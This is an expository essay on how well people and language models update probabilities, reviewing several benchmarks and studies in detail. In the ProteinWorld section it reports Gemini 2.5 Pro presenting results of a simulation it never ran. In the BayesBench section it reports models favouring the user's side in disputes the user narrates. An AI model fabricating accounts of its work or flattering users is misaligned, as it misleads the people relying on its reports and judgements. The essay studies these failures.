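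Phillips and Edwards (1966) found in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* that people usually changed their estimates by less than Bayes' theorem prescribes, and called this conservatism. The last column of the table shows an imaginary player with this fault, who breaks both norms. After two red chips, this player gives a probability of 0.70 that the bag is the mostly red one, but it is the mostly red one in 84% of such games.

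In the experiments, people's conservatism did not depend on the prior and stayed constant as the data accumulated, whereas Llama 3.1 70B's updates shrank over the course of a repeated game. People were less conservative when each chip carried less evidence. Edwards reports that they overreacted by the Bayesian standard when the evidence carried almost no information.

Conservatism could be a reasonable response to doubts about the experimenter's figures. The player who counts each chip at half its weight gives almost the same answers as a Bayesian who thinks the bags are 60–40. But Edwards cites an unpublished study by H. C. A. Dale in which people chose their own likelihoods and were still conservative. Edwards also considered whether people avoid the ends of the probability scale because answers there leave no room to move further. Groups that gave odds, which have no upper limit, were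 less conservative than a group that gave probabilities, but still clearly conservative.

When people were paid for good estimates, their estimates were closest to Bayesian under a linear payoff, which, like absolute error, rewards exaggeration. Phillips and Edwards note that this payoff also led to considerable overestimation. The incentive to exaggerate may have offset people's caution, so average answers close to the correct posterior don't prove that anyone is weighing the evidence correctly.

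### A coin over many turns

BayesBench, a set of tests released in June 2026, follows a language model's probabilities through a conversation in which evidence arrives a little at a time. It covers seven models with publicly available parameters from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. There are three tasks:

- estimating the bias of a coin from its flips
- working out what type of viewer someone is from their film ratings, then predicting how they will rate another film
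- judging a situation from an account by someone whose way of telling it may mislead, such as a patient who plays down symptoms.

In the coin task, the experimenters told the model the result of one flip per turn, for up to 100 flips. At intervals, they gave it the running totals of heads and tails, asked it to predict the next flip with a single letter, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. They scored the model by how far its predictions were, on average, from the Bayesian answer over the whole sequence.

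Larger models followed the evidence more closely but overreacted, giving more extreme probabilities than the Bayesian calculation. One reason for caution about this result is that the prompt described the coin's bias only as unknown, which does not fix a prior. After three heads in four flips, someone who initially considered every bias equally likely should give heads a probability of 0.67. Someone who strongly expected a nearly fair coin, as if they had already seen ten heads and ten tails, should give 0.54. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the two would give 0.75 and 0.71, so a different prior could explain a large discrepancy after four flips but not after 100.

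Second, the models had to predict a flip rather than state a probability. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, someone who always predicts heads is right 75% of the time, while someone who predicts heads on a random 75% of flips is right only 62.5% of the time. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the letter for heads may therefore be making the best guess rather than overestimating the coin's bias. Asking for the probability in words would help distinguish these explanations.

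The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers also depended on how the coin flips were presented. Its average error was 26 percentage points when flips arrived one per turn, 15 when they arrived in groups of ten, and 18 when all 100 came in one message. A coherent reasoner would have given the same answers each time, because the evidence was the same and the prompt included the totals. The difference between one flip per turn and a single message was smaller in larger models.

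### What final answers conceal

The film task has four types of viewer, making up 12%, 18%, 28% and 42% of users. The experimenters compared the models' probabilities with the Bayesian ones using the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. The table gives this distance as a percentage.

| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for next rating |
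|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type of viewer, but their probabilities for the next rating were further from the Bayesian ones. A test that scored only a single predicted rating could miss this. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that is certain of four stars predicts a rating only 0.35 stars above the correct average, but the distance between its distribution and the correct one is 65%.

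These distances reflect missing information as well as reasoning, because the Bayesian calculation used data that the prompt left out. The prompt gave each type's average rating for 50 films, while the calculation used the full spread of ratings. An average of three stars could mean that everyone of that type gives three, or that half give one and half give five. A five-star rating would be impossible in the first case and common in the second. The prompt also left out how each type rates the film in question. A model could therefore apply Bayes' theorem perfectly to the information in the prompt and still miss the reference posterior.

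In the third task, averages over the final answers hid a bias towards the user. The models judged 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When a simulated user told the story in conversation, the models considered the user less likely to be at fault than when they read the same facts with neutral acknowledgements between them. The bias was strongest early on, and larger models reduced it as they received more facts.

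By its end, the conversation had made the models less accurate when the user was at fault and more accurate when the user was not. These changes can cancel out in the balanced average, which changed little for most models. For example, if a model first gives the right verdict a probability of 0.8 in both kinds of case, and the conversation changes this to 0.7 when the user is at fault and 0.9 when the user is not, the average is still 0.8.

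### Classifying invented proteins

The BayesBench models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested what reasoning adds. In their ProteinWorld environment, a model has to identify an unknown protein by choosing experiments one at a time and updating its probabilities after each result. The proteins are fictional, so the model can't rely on memory. The prompt contains the prior and all the statistics needed to calculate the likelihoods.

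One small example has four proteins, each with a prior of 0.25. An experiment measures a property called the helix-torsion index and finds −1.47. Under the stated distributions, this result has a probability density of 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. The likelihood ratio between Xylocorein and Nebulase is 29, or 14.6 decibans, so the correct posteriors are 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma-4-31B without reasoning gave 0.643 and 0.357. It correctly ranked Xylocorein first but moved only 2.6 decibans towards it. With reasoning, it worked through the densities and gave the correct posterior to three decimal places.

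For the full test, Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds, each with eight proteins and six possible experiments. They compared each model's probabilities with those of an oracle, a program that starts from the same prior and applies Bayes' theorem exactly to the same results. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the correct probability to the model's, weighted by the correct probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and rises sharply when a model rules out a protein that is still a real possibility.

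All five open models tested soon diverged widely from the oracle when they answered without reasoning. The three that supported reasoning came close to a divergence of 0 when they used it, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

A harder version has no formula for the likelihoods, which one must instead approximate by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it reported the results of a simulation that had never taken place. When the experimenters told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations. It succeeded when it could write and run a program:

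| Source of the probabilities | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 |
| Gemini, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini, reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 |
| Oracle | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 |

The two experimental results in this example are almost no evidence about Somatoplexin, whose correct probability rises only from 0.25 to 0.26. With reasoning alone, Gemini raised the protein's odds by 12 decibans. When told not to simulate, it gave Somatoplexin a probability of zero, and if it then conditionalized, no later result could raise that probability.

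Filbry and colleagues also tested whether bad updates lead to worse choices of experiments. They compared the models with a second oracle that chose its own experiments, each time picking the one it expected to be most informative. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true protein was more than 30 percentage points below this oracle's. Gemma-4-31B matched the oracle with reasoning. Reasoning also reduced errors, but did not remove them, in a game of twenty questions where each model was judged against its own likelihoods.

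The 30-point gap shows that bad updates hurt performance, but not that the models chose bad experiments. A model can fall behind by choosing uninformative experiments or by misreading informative ones. Suppose an oracle that chooses its own experiments gives the true protein a probability of 0.90, and the model gives it 0.55. If a second oracle, which calculates exactly from the model's own results, gives 0.85, then poor choices account for only 5 points of the difference and misreading the results accounts for the other 30. Comparing the two oracles would directly measure the effect of the model's choice of experiments.

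### Marbles and the order of words

A model can also get a simple probability wrong for reasons unrelated to evidence. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave twelve models sentences about someone drawing a marble from a bag of, for example, 98 blue and 99 red marbles. They instructed the models to match their output probabilities to the numbers and measured the probability each model assigned to each colour as the next word. GPT-4o gave red 99.7%, although the correct figure is about 50%.

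For two colours, the scoring method measures the straight-line distance between the model's pair of probabilities and the correct pair. Converted to percentage points, GPT-4o's average error was about 28. GPT-3.5 had the smallest, about 21. A rule that always gives the more numerous colour 70% would be off by about 11.

A good guesser would choose the more numerous colour, but GPT-4o mini often chose the colour mentioned first, and Llama 3.1 8B the one mentioned second, whatever the numbers. The colour words themselves also mattered. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o mini favoured purple in all 100 combinations of numbers, although white was more numerous in half of them. When white came first, it tended to choose the more numerous colour. The size of the errors was also correlated with how often the numbers appear in ordinary text.

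Such biases can distort a measurement of updating even if the model weighs the evidence perfectly. BayesBench therefore asks each question several times, so that every option appears under every letter, and averages the probabilities. This cancels the bias if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability, as BayesBench assumes. But if the first position multiplies an option's odds by 4 and the second divides them by 4, a credence of 0.90 would appear as 0.97 and 0.69. The average would be 0.83, so the model would seem to underreact. Averaging the log-odds would recover 0.90.

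### When nobody knows the likelihoods

Edwards already saw the difficulty of moving from such games to real problems, where he wrote that it is almost impossible to determine the correct probabilities. He proposed building a complex artificial world with known probabilities and training people until they were experts on it. ProteinWorld comes close to this, except that the model reads the statistics in the prompt instead of learning them from experience.

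Edwards also distinguished between assessing how strongly each item of evidence bears on a hypothesis and combining those assessments. ProteinWorld gives the model all the information it needs to assess each item, so the near-perfect results show that models can calculate and combine likelihoods from a full description. They don't show that a model can judge how much a symptom or a witness statement should count. A model that fails in these games because it is bad at calculating with stated percentages could still have learned from medical texts how seriously to take chest pain.

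The same models were much less coherent when Filbry and colleagues asked them about future events. In separate conversations, Gemma-4-31B with reasoning gave a 70% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% that it would control at least 75%, although the second event can't be more probable than the first. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction. That share overstates how serious the contradictions were, because the test counted even the smallest discrepancy and the answers included some random variation. Within a single conversation, where Gemma could see its earlier answers, it contradicted itself in only one of 30 scenarios.

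BayesBench's medical cases have urgency labels but no known likelihoods. When simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, the largest models recognised nearly all emergencies. But across the seven models, error rates on cases labelled "urgent", one level below an emergency, ranged from 54% to 95%, often because the model called them emergencies. With enough cases, one can use the labels to check whether patients given a 70% probability of an emergency have one 70% of the time. But checking whether a model overreacted to a particular symptom requires knowing how often patients at each level of urgency report it, which the labels do not record.

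## Changes of mind that can be predicted in advance

A researcher can test one consequence of conditionalization using credences alone, without knowing the likelihoods. A coherent reasoner's credence after the next piece of evidence must, on average, equal its current credence, so a reasoner that expects the evidence to make it more confident should be more confident already.

The doctor at the clinic, who starts with a credence of 0.02 that a patient has the disease, can check this before running the test:

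| Result | Probability of this result | Credence afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.0552 | 0.290 | 0.016 |
| Negative | 0.9448 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.020 |

The posterior after a given result is the probability of having the disease and getting that result, divided by the probability of getting that result. Multiplying the posterior by the probability of the result therefore gives the probability of having the disease and getting that result. Adding these products for all possible results gives the expected posterior, which equals the probability of the disease, or the prior. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value.

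The doctor can still often predict the direction of the change, because only the average change must be zero. The credence will fall by 0.016 in 94% of cases and rise by 0.27 in the other 6%, so the falls and rises balance.

People's opinions sometimes seem to break this rule. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* discusses someone who is undecided about whether abortion is wrong and whether guns increase safety, and who treats the questions as unrelated. His credence that both claims are true or both are false is therefore 0.5. But he knows that he will soon form strong opinions on both, and that almost everyone who does so accepts both claims or rejects both. He can expect that credence to rise, so by the martingale property he should raise it now. Dorst, whom the essay criticises, argues that rational updating can produce such predictable changes.

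### Calibration towards a later opinion

The martingale property follows from the probability norm, but testing it is similar to testing calibration. A calibration test compares a reasoner's credences with the truth, while a martingale test compares them with the reasoner's own later credences. The claims it now gives a credence of 0.7 should later have an average credence of 0.7. If by then it has learned whether each claim is true, its later credences are all 0 or 1, and the two tests are the same.

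The test is easy to pass before the truth is known. A forecaster who gives every claim 0.99 and never changes its mind passes. The overconfident forecaster who mistook 60% and 40% for 90% and 10% also passes. The clue appears in half the cases, so this forecaster's credence moves from 0.5 to 0.9 half the time and to 0.1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The mistake shows up only once the outcomes are known, when the credences of 0.9 move to 1 or 0 and their average falls to 0.6.

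A reasoner can also fail the test without being incoherent. The property concerns the average posterior the reasoner expects, but an experimenter can only average the posteriors that actually occur. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the example of a person whose credence starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to 1 otherwise. This person may still be coherent, because they may have expected a third kind of signal, with a probability of 0.44, that would have reduced the credence to 0. Their expected posterior, by their own probabilities, would then still have been 0.5.

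Molavi proves that if an observer doesn't know what evidence someone expected, almost any change of belief is compatible with Bayesian updating. The main exception is giving some credence to a possibility that previously had none. The martingale test therefore tests coherence only if the reasoners are right about how their evidence arises, as they can be in a game with stated odds.

### Reasoning that reinforces a first impression

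*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to language models' reasoning to look for entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move further towards one's existing view. The models received no new evidence while they reasoned. An ideal Bayesian would already have drawn every conclusion from what it knew. A limited reasoner can learn by thinking, but it still should not expect its confidence to move in a particular direction.

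The six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, considered three kinds of question:

- whether future events on Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket would happen
- whether opinions posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView were right
- whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

The models either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the answer after each step. He et al. then fitted a straight line that predicts the change in this probability from its value before the change. The slope of the line is the Martingale Score, which should be 0 for a Bayesian. With a score of 0.1, a probability that starts at 0.7 gains on average 0.04 more than one that starts at 0.3.

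With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question, and 48 of those scores were statistically significant. The average scores over the six models, without any special instructions, were:

| | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Debate | −0.014 | 0.092 | 0.123 |

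These scores are per step, so if the score were 0.1 at every step, a gap of 0.20 between two credences would grow to 0.32 after five steps. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. The averages support this for forecasts but not for paper acceptance, and the scores for debate were less precise.

A positive slope does not always mean that views became more extreme. If every credence falls, but high ones fall less than low ones, the slope is positive even though the high ones have moved towards 0.5. A slope of zero is also compatible with a predictable change, such as a rise of 0.1 in every credence.

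One check on the score was to tell the models to argue only for their existing belief. On forecasts with step-by-step reasoning, their average score doubled to 0.062, as expected. On paper acceptance, however, three of the six scores became negative and the average fell to about zero. Either the instruction did not entrench the models on that task, or the score did not detect the entrenchment.

Where the truth was known, He and colleagues compared the score with accuracy. Among forecasts made with step-by-step reasoning, a score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than that of always saying 0.5, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a worse one. They did not find this relationship for paper acceptance, and suggest that this is because acceptance decisions are too noisy.

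The relationship makes sense if reasoning adds confidence without adding information, since unwarranted confidence worsens the Brier score, as it did for the overconfident forecaster. But if claims that a model gives a credence of 0.6 are true 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise its average credence in them above 0.6, and the Martingale Score would count this improvement as entrenchment. The results make this explanation less likely for forecasts, but nothing rules it out for ChangeMyView, which has no known answers.

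### What the judge model measured

These results depend on GPT-4o's ability to read another model's beliefs. He et al. compared its readings with those of other judge models and two people. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.78 for the models and 0.88 and 0.72 for the people, who each rated only about 20 problems.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they measured the confidence of the model that wrote the argument. The judge was prompted for its own belief as an independent observer, so a persuasive argument could change the judge's probability even if the model that wrote it was no more confident than before. The judge also gave a probability before the first step, which could only be its own opinion of the question.

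Another problem is that the judge saw all the steps at once. It was instructed to consider only the current and earlier steps, but the later ones may still have affected its estimates. Suppose a model's credence starts at 0.3 or 0.7 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1, so the correct score is 0. If seeing the later steps shifts the judge's estimate of each starting credence by 0.02 towards the final one, the measured score is 0.04. That is larger than the average for forecasts, but less than half the average for opinions. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove this bias.

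The evidence for entrenchment is therefore weakest for forecasts, where the scores are small enough that a slight hindsight bias could explain them. The larger scores on opinions are harder to dismiss, but they may partly reflect how persuasive the arguments were to GPT-4o.

### Overreaction in biochemical experiments

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of entrenchment. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best candidate in collections of proteins, molecules and chemical reactions. In one task, the models could choose among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, they picked five combinations and then received the measured results.

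In each round, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability that each option, such as each of the 12 ligands, belonged to the best combination. Akke and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate the Martingale Score and a measure from Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019).

The second measure compares how much someone's credences move with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence, and the uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and starts with a credence of 0.25 that both will be heads. If the first toss is tails, the credence falls to 0, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the credence rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement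 of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to 0.

More movement than reduction in uncertainty suggests overreaction or neglect of the prior, while less suggests underreaction or confirmation bias. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty among more than three thousand human forecasters of geopolitical events. However, the measure misses some predictable changes. Someone whose credence always goes from 0.5 to 0.75 passes, because both the movement and the reduction in uncertainty are 0.0625.

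In the biochemical tasks, the models' beliefs moved too much. The Martingale Score was negative at every step, so options with high credences tended to lose probability. Beliefs changed about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data, judged by the martingale property rather than by the outcomes of real experiments.

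Random errors in reading beliefs can produce the same pattern. If a model's credence stays at 0.5 but the judge reads it as 0.6 in one round and 0.5 in the next, the credence seems to have fallen from a high value, and if the first reading is 0.4, it seems to have risen from a low one. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfect Bayesian whose beliefs were read with such errors, and got a score of −0.035. They corrected for this by predicting each change from the reading one round before the change starts, whose error is separate from the errors in the change. The simulated Bayesian's score was then 0.002, but the real models' scores stayed negative. The correction assumes that errors don't carry over between rounds. If half of each error persisted into the next round, roughly half the false overreaction would remain.

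Bad priors could also explain some of the movement. If a chemist is 60% sure that a ligand is best, but such guesses are right only 30% of the time, good data will lower that credence on average. This would look like overreaction even if the chemist read the data perfectly. But the models overreacted to a similar degree when the prompt replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels such as car brands and birds, so mistaken chemical knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

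As a second check, Akke and colleagues inferred beliefs from the models' choices and again found overreaction. This is weaker support than it seems, because someone who tests one ligand today and another tomorrow may be exploring, without having changed their mind about which is best.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measured different changes. Akke and colleagues compared beliefs before and after new measurements, whereas He and colleagues followed beliefs as a model reasoned without new facts. A model could become more attached to a view while reasoning about it, then abandon it too readily when given new data. Akke and colleagues found that the models tended to choose candidates close to those already listed in the prompt, and they attribute the overreaction to this dependence on visible data.

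The scoring methods may also have widened the gap between the results. In the study of reasoning, the judge could see how each argument ended, which tends to raise the score. In the biochemical study, the judge read each round separately, so this bias could not arise. Any errors left after the correction, however, would lower the score. The noise correction alone does not explain the gap, because independent errors would also have lowered the scores that He and colleagues reported. The studies also used different models, and one asked yes-or-no questions while the other asked about many competing options. A new study could separate these explanations by giving the same models the same questions with and without new data and hiding the later steps from the judge.

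### A model that reads its own answers

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities instead of a judge. They asked a model to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one list, so that it saw its earlier answers before giving the next. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the probabilities should not change on average (the martingale property). Falck and colleagues had earlier found violations of this property in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers.

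On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers in its list and then settled. Starting the list with "seed" answers, which the model had given independently when asked the question in the ordinary way, reduced the drift. Training the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones also reduced it.

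Less drift did not always mean better calibration, as the results on CommonsenseQA show:

| How Llama gave its answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 74% | 0.152 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Extra training and five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |
| Ordinary question, one answer | 78% | 0.107 |

Adding seeds made the model more stable and more accurate but worsened its calibration, which the extra training then improved. On the other two sets of questions, calibration was better with five seeds than with none. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibration.

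The low accuracy without seeds suggests that asking for a list changed how the model answered. The instructions included a sample list of varied letters, so the model may have been predicting what such a list looks like as well as answering the question. Some of the early drift could therefore come from the format rather than a change in belief.

A model's probabilities can also be stable when it ignores the question. Suppose a model only copies from its list, choosing each answer in proportion to how often that answer has appeared. After three A's and one B, it gives A a probability of 0.75. This rises to 0.80 if it writes another A and falls to 0.60 if it writes B. The expected value is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, so the model satisfies the martingale property exactly, whether the right answer is A or B.

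## Biological hypotheses judged from real experiments

A model that copies from its own list has stable credences whatever the truth is, so a test of its judgement also needs outcomes. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) at the company Edison Scientific took these outcomes from published biology. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 short cases, called episodes, for training and 6,000 for testing. Nobody knows the likelihoods in these episodes, unlike in the games with chips and invented proteins. The model has to judge how much each experimental result should count, and the result of one further experiment then determines whether the hypothesis was true.

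### From a hypothesis to a held-out result

The episodes come from three domains:

- Drug effects: does a drug raise or lower the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells? The data come from a collection called Tahoe-100M.
- Gene knockouts: does a line of cancer cells need a certain gene in order to grow? The data come from the Cancer Dependency Map (DepMap), whose researchers switch genes off with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
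- Genetic variants: does a variant push a human trait in a stated direction? The data come from a catalogue of genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which search the DNA of many people for variants linked to traits.

In one episode, the hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells called HCT15. The model sees seven earlier results. Two show that belumosudil raised the gene's activity, by about 78% in lung cancer cells and by about 11% in another line of bowel cancer cells. The other five involve other drugs, one of them tested in HCT15, and show no clear effect. The model then states the probability that the held-out experiment will support the hypothesis. One of the models in the study answered 0.20, mainly because belumosudil had raised the gene's activity in both earlier results. The held-out experiment found that the drug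 raised the gene's activity by about 47%, so the hypothesis counts as false.

A hypothesis also counts as false if the held-out experiment finds no clear effect. In the drug domain, a hypothesis counts as true only if the change is statistically significant, reaches a minimum size and goes in the stated direction. In every domain, about half of the hypotheses are true.

The main test used 2,000 episodes per domain, each shown once with between 2 and 16 results. To study updating, Igoe and colleagues took 256 of these episodes per domain and asked the model for a probability with no results, then with the first result, then the first two, and so on up to 16. Each request was separate, so the model did not see its earlier answers.

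### Good rankings, low probabilities

The two frontier models in the study were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both set to reason at length. Opus 5 gave a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 74% of the time. The earlier examples used the same measure of discrimination, which researchers usually call AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed measure related to ECE.

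| | Drug effects | Gene knockouts | Genetic variants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, AUROC | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.765 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AUROC | 0.699 | 0.805 | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| Opus 5, calibration error | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.079 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, calibration error | 0.330 | 0.272 | 0.179 | 0.260 |
| Opus 5, Brier score | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.202 | 0.277 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Brier score | 0.339 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.288 |

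Always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. Both models did worse than that on average, by more than the statistical uncertainty, because their probabilities were too low, although Opus 5 did better on genetic variants. If all of Opus 5's errors on drug effects came from probabilities that were too low, it gave those hypotheses an average probability of about 0.17, when half of them were true.

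The models' probabilities were wrong mostly in scale. Igoe and colleagues corrected each model's log-odds in each domain by multiplying them by one number and adding another. They fitted the two numbers on half of the episodes and applied them to the other half. Opus 5's average Brier score improved to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.206, while their rankings hardly changed. The correction requires similar hypotheses with known outcomes, which a scientist with a new kind of experiment does not have.

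Even after correction, Opus 5 scored 0.223 on drug effects. A conventional statistical program, trained only on the measurements, without the names of the genes, drugs or cells, scored 0.221.

The 50:50 balance probably explains some of the low probabilities. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug collection show a significant change, and cells need the gene in 9.7% of the pairs in the knockout collection. The paper's example prompts do not mention that the benchmark's designers raised these shares to 50%. If a model starts from 0.09 and correctly adds 6 decibans for the results it is given, its answer will be 0.28, but 80% of such hypotheses in the balanced set are true. The same answer might be well calibrated on a random sample of real measurements. By Williamson's norm, a model with the published rates but no information about the benchmark's design ought to start from a low probability.

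The comparison with always saying 0.5 is therefore somewhat unfair, because that rule already reflects the balance. The results for genetic variants fit this explanation, since the catalogue consists largely of positive findings and both frontier models were best calibrated there, but the domains also differ in other ways. Researchers could test the explanation directly by telling the models about the balance and checking whether their probabilities rise.

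### Training on the outcomes of experiments

Igoe and colleagues also trained three versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and called them Ibis0. They trained two by reinforcement learning, one that answers immediately and one that reasons first. The model gave several answers to the same episode, and the training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The score was one minus the squared error of the stated probability, which is a proper scoring rule. They trained the third version, the classifier, with log loss. It uses a small added layer to turn the model's internal activity into a probability, and it produces no text.

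| | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Untrained Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

The training improved calibration far more than discrimination in the two versions that write their answers. Ibis0 with reasoning ranks hypotheses slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, and after the same correction, both have a Brier score of 0.206. The classifier keeps its advantage after the correction, with a Brier score of 0.171 against 0.200 for Opus 5.

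To measure how much of the improvement was domain-specific, Igoe and colleagues trained further classifiers on two domains and tested them on the third. These classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration over untrained Qwen3, but essentially none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses in each domain are true. A model that had learned only this proportion would be better calibrated in any of the three domains, without having learned to weigh evidence. The classifier that never saw genetic variants in training scored 0.299 on them, still worse than always answering 0.5.

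The training and test episodes also overlap. The held-out result had appeared as evidence in the training episodes for 53% of the test episodes on genetic variants, 10% of those on knockouts and under 1% of those on drugs. Removing these test episodes changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorised results had little effect on the scores.

### Comparing the size of an update with outcomes

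A Brier score measures the accuracy of a model's final credence. To assess the updates themselves, Igoe and colleagues calculated a slope, β, which compares the size of a model's updates with the size that the outcomes justify.

They took the 16 changes in log-odds from each episode, excluded those that were exactly zero, and sorted the rest into five groups, from the largest falls to the largest rises. The group with the average change closest to zero served as the reference. For each of the other groups, they calculated how much higher or lower the odds of a true hypothesis were than in the reference group, comparing only updates that started from similar credences. This is the justified difference, measured in decibans. β is the slope of the line through the origin that predicts the justified differences from the actual ones. It is 1 if the updates are the right size, below 1 if they are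 too large (overreaction) and above 1 if they are too small (underreaction). Because β judges updates by how often the hypotheses were true, it tests the calibration of changes in credence.

For example, the forecaster who mistook a 60%/40% clue for a 90%/10% one updated from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Those two updates are 19.1 decibans apart, but the true frequencies of 60% and 40% are only 3.5 decibans apart, so β is 3.5/19.1, or about 0.18. The conservative player who counts each poker chip at half its weight would have a β of 2.

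Every model in the study, including the frontier models, had a β below 1. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning had the lowest, 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Ibis0 without reasoning had the highest, 0.89, and was the only model whose margin of error included 1. The classifier had the best Brier score, but its β was 0.41, lower than those of the other two trained versions. Its updates were more than twice as large as the outcomes justified.

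The 50:50 balance matters much less here than it did for the levels. Raising the share of true hypotheses multiplies the odds in every group by about the same factor, which cancels in comparisons between groups.

Random variation is a more serious problem. The models that write their answers gave only one answer at each step, and their answers to the same prompt vary. This variation looks like overreaction and pushes β towards zero, as errors in reading beliefs did in the biochemical study. If it made up half of the variance in a model's updates, a model that reacted correctly to the evidence would have a β of about 0.5. Igoe and colleagues warn that this exaggerates the overreaction. They averaged four answers per episode in the main test, which would have reduced the problem here too. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its β of 0.41 is the clearest evidence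 of overreaction in the study. Even that figure includes updates that start from zero or one result, although the classifier was trained only on episodes with at least two.

β also excludes the cases where the probability did not change. Ibis0 without reasoning kept exactly the same probability about two thirds of the time. That was often right, since many of the results have little to do with the hypothesis, but β would not reflect any failure to react to a useful result. The model's β of 0.89 shows that when it did change its probability, the changes were about the right size.

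### How calibrated forecasts can move too much

The classifier can be fairly well calibrated after every result and still overreact. Suppose a forecaster has two independent clues about H, each of the 60%/40% kind, and bases each forecast on one of them, picked at random. It says 0.6 if that clue is present and 0.4 if it is absent, so it is perfectly calibrated every time. When it forecasts again without new evidence, it sometimes picks the other clue and moves from 0.6 to 0.4. When this happens, one clue is present and the other absent, so H is true 50% of the time. When it stays at 0.6, H is true 63% of the time. These frequencies differ by 2.3 decibans, while the forecasts differ by 3.5, so β is about 0.66.

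The forecaster mistakenly ignores one clue whenever it uses the other. The classifier may make a similar mistake if each added result changes how it interprets the earlier ones, but the study did not test this.

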